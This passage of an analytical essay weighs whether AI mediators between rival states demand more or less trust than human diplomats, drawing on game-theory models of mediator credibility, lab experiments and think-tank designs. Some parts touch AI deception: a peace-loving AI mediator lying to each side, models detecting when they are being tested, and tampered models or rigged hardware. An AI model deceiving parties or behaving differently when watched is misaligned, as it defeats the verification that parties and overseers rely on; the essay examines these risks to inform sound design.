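The third worry is that a flaw in a widely used model could appear in every negotiation that used it, at the same time and in the same direction. When Sukhodrev mistranslated Kosygin in 1967, negotiations elsewhere went on as before. A second copy of the model would have the same flaw, so it would be no more use as a check than a second Crypto machine. Even finding the flaw could do harm. Outsiders can test a model for bias, and Dialogue Action thinks that proof of bias could shatter the parties' trust in both the process and the mediator.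 That proof would affect every dispute that used the model.

Finally, unlike an interpreter or a bank, a language model has no career or money of its own to lose if it breaks its word. It might still keep its word if it had something like a sense of honour, but *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human honour is a particular emotional shortcut that evolution happened to find, and that training is unlikely to find the same one. The page also points out that honour is unreliable in people, and that not every culture expects its members to keep deals with strangers and foreigners. It discusses bargains with AI systems in general, which include an AI mediator's promise of confidentiality.

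An AI mediator could need more trust than a diplomat, in one of the two senses set out earlier, even if it betrayed its users less often, because the parties would have less evidence of its good faith.

### The case for less trust

The case that AI mediation demands less trust starts from how little anyone can find out about a human mediator. Nobody can inspect her intentions or run the same negotiation twice to see whether she would treat the other side the same way. If she promises to keep a secret, she can change her mind. A program is easier to examine. Each side can take a copy, test it on thousands of invented disputes, swap the countries' names and see whether the proposed border moves. The rivals can then settle on one version and agree that neither will change it alone. If all this works, they know more about their mediator than they could know about a human one, so they have less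 to take on trust.

Some people in peacebuilding find this attractive. *AI and future mediation*, an article from the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, describes a possible future in which virtual agents act as mediators themselves and give the parties a safe and neutral space.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational*, describes how such a mediator might work. Its main example is a group of AI laboratories that would all slow down if the others did, but are afraid to say so. The laboratories first review and approve the mediator's code, including the instructions to the language model. Each then sends its true position in encrypted form. Only the mediator can read these positions, because it runs in a secure enclave (a protected part of a processor whose contents its owner is not supposed to read or change). The model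 works out whether a deal is possible. If it is, the parties receive the minimum conditions. If not, they learn only that there is no deal, and the system deletes what they sent.

The author concludes that nobody would need to trust any person or organisation, only that the hardware and code work as specified. This would remove the harm done by limited disclosure, because a government could safely be frank with a mediator that could not leak. But the author acknowledges that the idea is an untested sketch, that language models have biases that could favour certain outcomes, and that a party that benefits from hiding its position has little reason to join.

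Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out several designs in more detail. Three of them, in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, correspond to tasks that states now give to human intermediaries:

- **Negotiation.** Each party has its own AI delegate, which learns what the party wants. The delegates talk through a separate neutral system that can hear confidential information from both and searches for deals that both would like. The parties see a proposal and decide.
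- **Arbitration.** The parties agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator. It confirms with them what their contract means, collects records and interviews each side, simulates a debate where they disagree, and gives a reasoned judgment. It may then release money from escrow automatically. Either side can pay for a second look, for human auditors, or ultimately for a court.
- **Monitoring.** An AI auditor reads all of one party's confidential data, answers only the questions that both parties agreed on, and reports whether anyone seems to have tried to mislead it. Its operators then delete the data.

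The monitoring design is the most relevant to rival states. An arms inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see things the country has good reason to hide. A machine that reported only whether the country was complying, and deleted everything else, would make some agreements possible for the first time. Arbitration goes further than mediation in the strict sense, because a party that agrees to it can't refuse the result.

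Forethought doesn't think these systems are ready for serious disputes. It states that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation "isn't possible today", and that the full version of its arbitrator would need to be fairer and more neutral than anyone can yet make it. AI systems also can't weigh conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world, and judging a ceasefire consists mostly of weighing such evidence. Even if a system were neutral, people would need to be convinced of that before they agreed to be bound by its decisions. Forethought suggests starting with questions such as the temperature of an office, or running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary one whose decision counts. It expects diplomacy to adopt these tools later than business. The claim that a machine needs less trust therefore applies to systems that someone might build, as its most careful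 supporters acknowledge.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay that its author labels speculative, makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on perfect checks. It credits its main idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power is about to overtake an established one. The essay argues that there is almost always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, since fighting destroys things they could have divided. States fight anyway, partly because they hide what they know and partly because they can't bind themselves to a deal. The rising power may promise to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to that once it is stronger, so the declining power may prefer to fight while it still can. Courts and police make promises believable within a country, but rival powers have never had an equivalent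 that they would trust with the weapons needed to bind them.

The author thinks an AI system could fill the gap because it could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. The parties don't need to trust the system absolutely, because a deal only has to be better than the alternative, which might be a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind in a few months. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a bargain of this kind, in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

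When the alternative to mediation is worse, parties need less trust to accept a mediator, but the threshold falls by the same amount for a human, so desperation alone doesn't favour AI. A guarantee that the AI follows fixed rules would favour it, but the parties would again face the problem of checking that it does.

The author accepts that inspecting a model doesn't reveal how it will behave and that every method of verification itself needs verifying. But the author replies that states need only enough verification, and that they have made treaties without being able to read each other's minds. The author expects leaders to come to trust the enforcing system because the AI systems that already run their armies and economies will explain why the deal is good. That may well be how it would happen, but it gives a leader little independent reason for trust, since one AI system would be vouching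 for another.

The essay also covers enforcement, and its author acknowledges that a betrayal or an unfair bargain that the system carried out faithfully could be permanent. The settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it, and leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could take everything from everyone else. A commenter on the essay suggested that rising stakes might also make a state too frightened of losing to wait for an agreement, and lead it to attack instead.

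### The case for judging each task separately

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held a workshop with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, the 2026 report on the workshop by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, concludes that AI should work inside procedures that a human mediator controls. Mediation consists of many jobs, and in some of them a person can check what the AI produced before anyone relies on it, so a mistake does little harm. Other jobs depend on things no one can check this way, such as a judgment about what a leader could persuade his own side to accept, or a relationship with a suspicious commander. On this view, a mediation team should use AI for the jobs it can check, and a person should stay responsible for the whole process.

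The workshop found that mediators struggle most with conflicts that involve many actors and with scattered information. Atalan and colleagues think AI could help by summarising information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring signed agreements. Participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report recommends training and operating rules for mediators, tests designed for mediation, and secure partnerships with foreign ministries and international organisations. It proposes starting small, with a pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios.

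This has been a common position for some time. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, called for research on "hybrid peacemaking intelligence", which would combine mediators and machines. Arbitrators are having a similar argument. At a conference in The Hague in June 2025, described on FutureDR.org, two teams debated whether tribunals should have to use AI for everything except an arbitrator's core tasks, which leaves open what those tasks are. RT reported in October 2026 that Grigory Karasin, a Russian senator and former ambassador to Britain, was willing to let AI suggest concepts and work on details but thought it could not replace interpreters.

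Karasin's example is a little surprising, because interpreting seems the most modest of an intermediary's tasks and almost everyone lists translation among the things AI can do. But someone can check a written translation before it is used, while an interpreter's words take effect as soon as the other leader hears them. The time available for checking may matter more than the difficulty of the task.

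Practitioners' examples support separating tasks more finely than by stage of the negotiation. Between 2014 and 2018, the European monitoring mission in Ukraine found that one incident could look like several violations when several cameras or observers detected it. Dialogue Action suggests that AI could combine such reports into one event. It also suggests a shared database for Cyprus, where the record of sixty years of negotiations has become too large to use and myths have developed about what the parties agreed. In both cases, people could check the AI's work against the original records. Deciding that an incident is a breach is a different task, though it also counts as monitoring.

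Some of the work of mediation may be valuable because it is slow. Dialogue Action argues that when enemies explain their views to each other, the conversation builds the relationship on which an agreement depends, and a system that collected their positions and calculated the overlap would skip that conversation. Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who teaches at Harvard Law School, uses language models to look for blind spots in disputes between people with very different worldviews. But in the Belfer Center discussion he doubted that they could deal with conflicts over sacred values, and he warned against "AI Solutionism", the belief that a tool can resolve a deeply human conflict because the tool exists. In *AI in peacebuilding and mediation*, written for the Finnish foundation CMI, Giovanardi (2025) says more firmly that trust is essential in mediation and "cannot be replicated by machines".

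This approach avoids the hardest version of the question, because the rivals trust a human mediator who relies on software, rather than sharing an AI mediator. But if someone has altered the software, it can still mislead an honest mediator, and anything a party says in confidence may pass through it. The parties have to trust the mediator to check its output. Atalan and colleagues describe mediation teams as small, short of time and short of secure analytical support. Those conditions are reasons to use AI, but they are also reasons to expect people to skip the checking, as Witkoff reportedly did when he went without his own interpreter.

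### Who benefits from each answer

Diplomats and mediators gain if everyone believes that machines can't do their work. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* quotes a Belfer Center report's claim that AI could cut foreign ministries' staff to a bare minimum within fifteen to twenty years. Governments that mediate often have an interest in keeping the role too, since it brings them influence. A strong state might also prefer human mediation for a less creditable reason, if it benefits from secrecy and pressure and would lose by entering its real position into a neutral system.

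The companies that would sell the systems are on the other side. *Can AI mediate conflict better than humans?* describes a growing set of entrepreneurs and experts pitching AI tools for resolving disputes. Countries with advanced AI industries would gain if others accepted their models as neutral. Forethought has no product to sell in these sketches, but it published them partly to encourage people to build this kind of technology. In the post about AI and cryptography, an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, wrote much of the case for trusting AI systems as mediators. The post's author contributed the core idea, and Claude developed the theoretical background and drafted the text.

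Making trust depend on the task suits almost everybody who was at the CSIS workshop. Mediators keep control, technology experts get pilots and partnerships, and think tanks get evaluations to design. The workshop's partner, the Doha Forum, meets in Qatar, which African Leadership Magazine's *Doha Forum 2025* calls "something of a serial mediator". Technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, also took part in Dialogue Action's roundtables. The conclusion may still be correct, but agreement among people it suits is weak evidence for it.

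Statements people make against their own interest deserve more weight. Forethought, for example, says the necessary neutrality doesn't exist yet, and Conciliation Resources is willing to imagine a machine doing its own profession's job.

### Four points of disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on four questions of fact or theory, and someone who changed their mind about one of them might well change their answer.

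One question is whether a mediator with no reputation or interests can be believed. People who think AI mediation demands more trust see fear of punishment as the main thing that keeps an intermediary honest. But a machine with no career to protect also has no ambition to win a peace prize and no family to threaten. Game theorists have studied what a mediator must want in order to be believed, and their results don't simply favour one side.

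The view that AI mediators need less trust than human ones relies on checking more than the other two do. It fails if rivals can't tell whether the program they tested is the one running, or if a system that behaved well in a thousand simulated disputes behaves differently in a real one. If rivals can confirm that the tested program is running and that it behaves as well in real disputes, much of the opposing argument fails, because hidden reasons and secret alterations would be much less dangerous.

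Both sides also appeal to scale. A system that handles many disputes builds a track record faster than any diplomat, but it can repeat a fault across them just as quickly. It could also spread a single idea of fairness. The blog Prepare for AI raises the concern that a system handling millions of disputes would quietly standardise what counts as a resolution, even if it made no mistakes by its own criteria.

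The remaining disagreement is about how parties respond, and there is some direct evidence, though little of it comes from anything like a war. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), people's trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts whether an AI system or a human prepared them for a negotiation, but the two groups had only 20 and 18 people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested trade-offs more often than human ones, which is evidence about their skill more than about whether anyone would confide in them. A March 2026 presentation to UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, pointed out that no study had yet compared AI with a trained professional mediator. Giovanardi's claim that machines can't reproduce the trust between people is therefore based mostly on what mediators say about their own work.

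## Can a mediator with no reputation or interests be believed?

In game theory, mediators who only want peace are hard to believe. Some of the results also apply to machines, and one may fit machines better than people.

### Why rivals doubt a peacemaker's warning

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade the ruling generals to withdraw. He finally sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that without a settlement Britain would fight and the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Argentina went to war anyway. In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to see the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, who then accepted NATO's terms. A Russian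 source said afterwards that the Russians had told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British. He would have wanted Argentina to expect a fight even if he had doubted there would be one, so his warning gave Galtieri no information. Russia sided with Serbia. If the Russians had thought NATO was bluffing, they would have had every reason to tell Milosevic, so he could believe them when they said it wasn't. Two cases don't prove much, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the invasion threat hardly mattered.

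Both warnings were cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and so persuade only if the speaker has no reason to lie. Rivals can't get around this problem by sending their own claims through a mediator, because a state that would bluff to its enemy would also bluff to the mediator. Kydd therefore assumes that the mediator has some information of its own, perhaps from spies or from talking to third parties, and asks when it would pass that information on honestly. His model has four steps:

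1. Two states are dividing something worth 1. The first is content with the present division. The second may or may not prefer war to it, depending on its cost of fighting, which the first doesn't know.
2. The mediator receives a signal about whether the second state's cost is high or low. The signal is right more often than not.
3. The mediator tells the first state what the signal was, truthfully or otherwise.
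4. The first state makes an offer, and the second accepts it or fights.

In Kydd's numerical example, the first state holds 0.6 of the prize. It would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would do it harm equal to 0.3 of the prize. It thinks the second state is equally likely to fight over the present division or accept it, and the mediator's signal is right 60% of the time. Suppose the signal is that war would do the second state great harm, so it probably won't fight. If the mediator reports this and the first state believes it, the first state's best offer keeps 0.5 for itself, and the risk of war is 20%. If the mediator lies and says the second state is ready to fight, the first state keeps only about 0.42, and the risk of war falls to about 3%.

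A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie, telling each rival that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. Because the mediator would give this warning whatever its signal was, neither rival learns anything from it, and both bargain as if there were no mediator.

The mediator will report both kinds of signal honestly only if it cares how much the first state gets. With the same numbers, and if war also lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.3, it must value the first state's share at least 78% and at most about 138% as much as that state does. Above the upper limit, the mediator is what Kydd calls "more royalist than the king" and would hide a real danger of war to discourage concessions.

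Mediators who meet this condition are rare, because a friend of one side seldom has much new information about the other. Haig knew the British well because he had worked with them for years, which was also why Argentina didn't trust him.

### When a reputation for honesty helps

Besides giving warnings, a mediator can help each side judge whether the other will keep an agreement, for instance whether a government will leave a rebel group alone once the rebels have disarmed. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) examines a mediator who knows something about how trustworthy each side is and can vouch for it. A mediator who wants only cooperation vouches for everyone, so its assurances are worthless for the same reason its warnings are.

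This time partisanship hurts the mediator's credibility. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) shows that a mediator who favours one side can be honest with that side about its rival, because it doesn't want its friend cheated. But it will always encourage the rival to cooperate, whether or not its friend means to keep the bargain. Russia could warn Serbia about NATO, but by this reasoning it could not have convinced NATO that Serbia would keep its promises. If the two sides deal with a mediator just once, they can both believe it only if it would rather see the agreement collapse than see either side exploit the other. A mediator might feel this way if it prefers a compromise to a victory by either side and doesn't fear war so much that it would say anything to prevent one.

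The condition is less strict when a mediator works repeatedly. In the repeated version of Kydd's model, parties keep hiring a mediator until it vouches for a state that then cheats, after which nobody hires it again. A mediator that values future work therefore has a reason to warn parties about an untrustworthy partner, even when the warning prevents a deal. This incentive can make up for limited bias or indifference to the issue, but not for strong bias.

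Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add a different penalty to Kydd's 2003 model. The penalty for lying equals the probability that the mediator is caught multiplied by the size of the lie. If that probability is high enough, even a mediator who wants only peace will tell the truth. The probability needed is higher when the mediator has more to lose from a war and when the lie is smaller.

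They argue that exposure is more likely for democracies, because they have a free press and inquisitive legislatures. In 1852 the US Senate demanded details of an American envoy's mission to mediate between St. Domingo and Haiti, and the New York Times published his instructions in full, including when he should threaten a blockade. After that, he would have found it hard to mislead either side about his orders. Membership of the same international organisations should also help, because these bodies supply facts that contradict a dishonest mediator.

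Crescenzi and colleagues tested the idea that fear of exposure keeps mediators honest, using disputes over territory, rivers and maritime rights in the Western Hemisphere between 1816 and 2001. States mediated more often and more successfully if they were democracies, if democracy was more widespread in the world, and if the disputants belonged to more of the same organisations. The effect on success is harder to interpret because states tend to turn to mediation when it is likely to work. The results fit the theory but don't prove it, because the data cover who mediated and how each dispute ended, but not whether anyone lied.

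### Tests of bias

Kydd's two models predict that bias helps a mediator who is urging a friend to give way but harms one who is vouching for a friend. To support the first prediction, Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states did worse when the mediator was their own ally, as they would if they had taken a friend's advice to concede. But many of those mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have pressed their allies with threats and rewards instead of persuading them.

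Oestman and Wilson (2023), in *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, tested something close to the second prediction in a laboratory at Rice University. They sorted 144 participants into two groups that competed in a lottery, where people could spend their own money to destroy the other group's tickets. On average, participants destroyed between 28% and 52% of the tickets.

Members of the two groups then played a trust game. The first player sent some money, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Half the time an "accident" destroyed between a quarter and all of the returned money, so a second player who kept everything could hope that the first would blame bad luck. Some pairs had no monitor, some had one that always reported truthfully whether an accident had happened, and some had one that gave a false report half the time, always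 to the second player's advantage.

First players sent more money when the monitor was truthful than when it was biased, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). One of three statistical tests found a difference in the pattern of amounts. The biased monitor did not increase trust compared with having no monitor. Second players returned somewhat more under the truthful monitor than under the biased one (p = 0.06), and clearly more under the biased one than with no monitor (p = 0.006). Oestman and Wilson describe their findings as "instructive, but not fully convincing".

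The monitors were two computer programs, and the participants knew it. Neither program had a reputation or interests. They differed only in how often they misreported and in whose favour, and people still adjusted their behaviour a little. This is mildly encouraging for using machines to judge compliance. But the experimenters told the participants how reliable each monitor was, and two rival states would have to find that out for themselves.

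Another way to deal with bias is to use mediators who lean in opposite directions. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, measured the combined leanings of the mediators in attempts to end civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Balanced efforts, in which some mediators favoured the government and others the rebels, were more likely to produce an agreement. The size of this effect depended on how many mediators took part, and balance had unexpected effects on whether the agreement stopped the violence. Menninga argues that balanced mediators ease each side's fear that the other will break its word.

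### When the mediator knows only what the rivals tell it

The mediators discussed so far have their own sources of information. Many mediators have none, and learn about a dispute by shuttling between the parties and asking. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, show that such a mediator can't help if the rivals are hiding how costly they would find a war.

In their example, country 1 proposes a division of something worth 1, and country 2 accepts or fights. A war would cost country 1 0.1, which everyone knows. It would cost country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds, and only country 2 knows which. If country 1's chance of winning is p, country 2 will accept any proposal that leaves country 1 with no more than p plus country 2's own cost of war. Country 1 therefore has two sensible choices:

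- **Play safe and keep p + 0.1.** Country 2 accepts whatever its cost is.
- **Gamble and keep p + 0.5.** Country 2 accepts if its cost is 0.5. If its cost is 0.1 it fights, and the war is worth p − 0.1 to country 1.

The gamble earns, on average,

½(p − 0.1) + ½(p + 0.5) = p + 0.2.

This is better than p + 0.1, so country 1 accepts a 50% risk of war. If p is 0.4, it chooses an even chance of 0.9 or 0.3 over a certain 0.5.

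The war is wasteful, and country 2 could prevent it by revealing its cost if country 1 could believe it. But if country 1 believed whatever country 2 said, country 2 could gain 0.4 by claiming the low cost when it had the high one. It would therefore claim the low cost in either case, and country 1 would learn nothing from the claim.

Suppose a mediator now asks country 2 in private. If the answer will affect country 1's offer, country 2 has the same reason to lie to the mediator as it had to lie to country 1. If the answer won't affect the offer, country 2 may as well be truthful, but the mediation makes no difference. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the hidden information is about the cost of war, rivals who talk through a mediator can reach exactly the outcomes they could have reached by talking directly. This holds for every bargaining procedure in which each state can reject a settlement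 and fight, whether the mediator favours one side, wants peace on any terms or has no preference.

A footnote in the same paper describes the exception, a mediator that can see country 2's cost for itself and doesn't care whether there is war or peace. It would have no reason to lie, so country 1 could believe it. Country 1 would then ask for the right amount each time, and there would be no war. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting a mediator with no interests. But only country 1 would benefit in this example. Its average gain would rise to p + 0.3, while country 2 would get only what it could have had by fighting, and so would have no reason to welcome a mediator who knew its cost.

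The mediator's information also has to be something the rivals can't get themselves. Fey and Ramsay exclude news reports and the internet for this reason. Most of what a language model learns in training is excluded too, since each rival can consult its own model. One of their examples of a mediator with real information is Robert Gates, who in 1990 showed Indian and Pakistani leaders American intelligence and war game results to convince them that neither would gain from a war. Carter had even better information at Camp David, from Sadat's intercepted messages, but a mediator that knows a state's secrets without asking has probably been spying on it.

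The evidence on informed mediators supports the same conclusion, though it can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of influence. Fey and Ramsay report Burcu Savun's estimates that mediators with a lot of independent information succeed about 40% of the time, compared with about 1% for those with none. Savun measured information by embassies, trade and alliances, all of which also give a mediator leverage. In an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 212 students at the University of Maryland acted out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only listen and pass messages made agreement more likely, but they didn't increase what the two sides earned and may have reduced it. Mediators who could also offer aid or impose sanctions increased it.

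### When a rule binds the mediator

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reach a more hopeful result in *Mediation and Peace*. In their model each state is either strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. The mediator has no information of its own and no power to enforce anything. Unusually, it follows a fixed rule about what to do after hearing each side's confidential report, and the rule sometimes requires it to abandon the talks.

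Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, chose numbers that make the rule easy to follow. The prize is 100, and a war shrinks it to 70. Two equally matched states would end a war with 35 each, while a strong state would take all 70 from a weak one. Half of all states are strong. The best rule is then:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
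| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side with probability 5/8, and 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise walks out, so that war follows |

The mediator's threat to walk out removes a weak state's incentive to lie about its strength. A weak state that admits its weakness can expect 43.75 on average. If it claims to be strong, it does better against another weak state, but against a strong one it risks a war in which it would get nothing. The gain and the risk cancel out, so lying also averages 43.75. If the mediator never walked out, lying would average 56.25, and all weak states would lie.

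Strong states agree to the 50–50 proposals because they don't know whether their rival is weak or strong. A strong state that hears "50–50" can work out from the rule that its rival is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Fighting would then be worth (3/7 × 70) + (4/7 × 35) = 50, no more than accepting. War breaks out only when two strong states meet and the mediator walks out, which happens in one case in eight. If the rivals told each other the truth directly, nobody could keep a strong state uncertain about its rival, and with these numbers war would break out in at least one case in five.

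Hörner and colleagues also find that their mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. Where their assumptions hold, rivals could keep the right to refuse a settlement without raising the risk of war.

The two papers disagree because they assume the rival is hiding different things, as each notes in a footnote. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the rival hides its own cost of war. That cost determines what the rival will accept but doesn't affect what the other state would gain by fighting, so keeping the other state uninformed achieves nothing. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, the rival hides its strength, which determines who would win. A strong state accepts half only because its rival might be strong too, and a mediator can use that uncertainty.

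A binding rule would not change Fey and Ramsay's result, because their proof covers a mediator with no preferences, who would follow any rule as willingly as another. Hörner and colleagues concede that if their mediator can't commit to walking out, it may do no better than direct talks. Mediation without independent information therefore helps only when the rivals are uncertain about strength and the mediator can't abandon its rule. Galtieri misjudged Britain's resolve (how willing it was to fight), so a mediator that had only Britain's word could not have corrected him, however strict its rule.

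Casella and colleagues tested the rule on 144 people at Columbia University. In one condition, the mediator was a computer that displayed its rule throughout. When half the players were strong, 57% of weak players' messages to the computer admitted weakness, compared with 31% when players wrote directly to their opponents. When a third were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. In another condition, participants took turns as mediator without announcing a rule, and weak players admitted weakness 38% and 49% of the time, respectively. Weak players were more candid with a computer they knew would follow a published rule than with an amateur who was free to do anything, though a professional mediator might have done better than the amateurs.

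The extra honesty didn't produce more peace. Under the version of the rule that leaves strong players unsure of their opponent's strength, accepting half and fighting are worth exactly the same to them, so a little dishonesty can make fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who hears "50–50" can expect about 50.3 from fighting, compared with 50 from accepting. Players who strayed from the ideal strategy lost little individually, but together they caused many more conflicts than the theory predicts. Governments have more experience and better advice than students, but they would also be less sure of the probabilities.

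### Could a machine be the automaton?

Kydd rejected the kind of theory that Hörner and colleagues later built on, as applied to international relations. He objected that the mediator in such models is "really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs". To keep the parties honest, it must sometimes let a conflict happen after learning enough to prevent it. Suppose both sides have told a human mediator that they are strong. She knows that both would accept a 50–50 split and that people will die if she walks out, so she will propose the split. Weak states can foresee this, so they will claim to be strong too, and the threat of conflict no longer keeps them honest.

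Unlike the human mediator, a program could follow a rule to walk out half the time, using a random number to decide. Kydd's objection therefore favours machines, provided rivals can confirm that the program follows its rule, which is a separate problem. But some people may also be able to make such a commitment. Hörner and colleagues believe that human mediators and disputants often recognise the value of a commitment to quit, and Casella and colleagues think a professional with a long-term reputation could make one.

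The rule would have to bind people as well as the program. In the model, a walk-out leads to war. In practice, the operators could restart the system, or the two governments could call a human mediator. A weak state that expects a second attempt will not fear the walk-out, so it will lie in the first. The rivals would have to promise not to resume talks that both wanted, and nobody has explained how they could make that promise binding.

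The rule is also very hard to defend when it works as intended, because the only states that end up at war are strong ones that told the truth. A government would have to explain to its citizens that it went to war because of a random number, even though both sides would have accepted an equal split. I doubt many leaders would agree to this, and those who did might switch the machine off when the number meant war.

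The automaton in these models is also much simpler than an AI mediator. It needs a short table and a source of random numbers, and a programmer could have written it decades ago. Rivals would want an AI system for tasks a table can't do, such as reading documents, interviewing officials and drafting terms. Those tasks require a language model, whose behavior comes from training, and training doesn't bind a model to a rule the way a table binds a simple program.

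Developers generally train language models to be helpful and avoid causing harm. If that gives a model something like a preference for peace, it has the same credibility problem as Kydd's well-meaning mediator. It could reduce the risk of war by telling each side that the other is about to fight, so a rival that understood this would discount its warnings. Training the model to care more about peace would make this worse, because in Kydd's 2003 model, doubling the mediator's cost of war doubles the partisanship it needs to be believed.

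Honesty therefore matters more than goodwill in an AI mediator. Kydd's pessimism depends on the assumption, stated in the 2006 article, that mediators have "no intrinsic commitment to honesty". A system that would not deceive either side even to prevent a war would not have this problem. Human mediators may have such scruples too, but a dishonest mediator would also claim to have them. The rivals could at least test a machine by counting how often it lies in simulated disputes where a lie would prevent a war.

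Honesty of this kind also has to rule out selective reporting. A system that reported only true facts, but chose the alarming ones, would do what the peace-loving mediator does. An honest system could still keep secrets. Under the rule of Hörner and colleagues, a strong state that hears "50–50" doesn't learn its rival's strength, but nobody has deceived it, because it knew the rule beforehand.

A machine that cares about nothing, like the indifferent mediator in Fey and Ramsay's footnote, has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to tell the truth either. Kydd compares this case to asking a stranger the time. The stranger gains nothing by misleading anyone, so people can reasonably expect an honest answer. But games of cheap talk always have another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the speaker's words mean nothing and nobody listens. Indifference is also fragile, because the slightest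 reward from one side is enough to sway a mediator with no stake in the result. For a machine, that reward might be a small change to its training or instructions.

### Whose reputation is at stake?

The company that develops the system does have something to lose. The rivals in a dispute could treat the developer as the mediator in Kydd's repeated model and permanently stop using its system once it vouches for a cheat. This works only if the developer controls what the system does, the rivals can detect a betrayal, and the lost business is worth more to the developer than what it gained by cheating.

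The last condition is difficult to meet when the stakes are a war. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's reputation is worth $10 billion and that a rigged clause has a 2% chance of being discovered. The expected cost of rigging it is $200 million. A government that cares where a border runs might pay more than that, or it might order a company under its jurisdiction to comply. By the reasoning of Crescenzi and colleagues, the deterrent is weakest for small distortions, and a government would ask for a small one, such as a slight tilt in the wording of one clause. A complete record of everything the system told each side, which human mediators rarely leave, would raise the chance of detection. A developer in a country with a free press might also have more to fear from journalists and its own employees.

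What the reputation is for also matters. Kydd's mediator loses its job when it vouches for someone who cheats, so it has a reason to be honest. A company selling mediation software would be more likely to advertise how many disputes end in agreement. If customers choose on that basis, the company profits from whatever gets the parties to sign, and its system has the peace-lover's problem for commercial reasons. Rivals who want an honest mediator should instead ask how often its warnings and assurances turned out to be right.

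A company's reputation restrains its owner only if the owner wants to keep the business going for its own sake. The CIA and the BND, which owned Crypto AG, used its good reputation to sell rigged encryption machines.

Paying the developer a flat fee to remove its stake in the outcome may not help either. In an experiment on trust between strangers, Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács (2015), in *Intermediaries in Trust*, found that people tended to invest more, and get more back, when the intermediary's reward rose with the interests of the person taking the risk. Fixed payments did worse than any other arrangement. When two rivals are both taking a risk, the equivalent would be a developer that loses money whenever its system misleads either of them. The developer would then have roughly the preference that Kydd's honest broker needs, which is to favor no deal over one in which one side cheats the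 other.

A developer's nationality can also make a system more credible. In a crisis between the United States and China, Beijing would have more reason to believe a warning of American resolve from a Chinese-built system than from a neutral one, just as Milosevic had reason to believe Chernomyrdin. Washington would likewise have more reason to believe a warning of Chinese resolve from an American system. Menninga's finding about balanced teams gives this some support, although it concerns human mediators in civil wars. Two partisan systems could each pass on unwelcome warnings to their own side. Neither could vouch for its own government to the other side, so the rivals would still need a system whose honesty both could check for that task.

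## Can rivals check that the machine is what it claims to be?

An AI system's honesty should be easier to check than a diplomat's, because engineers can copy a model and rerun it. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Anyone who has the file can also record every calculation behind an answer.

Rivals who read the file of a model's weights would learn much less than they might expect. Developers choose how a model learns but not the individual numbers in the file, and nobody has a key to what those numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Someone who holds a mediator's weights is in roughly the position of a doctor who can see every cell in a scan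 of a diplomat's brain but still can't tell which side he favours.

Rivals can also judge the system by its behaviour, and being able to rerun it is an advantage over a human mediator. But models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in simulated disputes is weaker evidence than it seems.

A government also has three more specific doubts, and each needs its own evidence. Someone may have altered the model before the two sides agreed to use it. The program running at the talks may not be the one they tested. And the hardware may be rigged to report that it is running the agreed program while it runs another, or to let its owner read what the parties submit.

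### Tampering before the agreement

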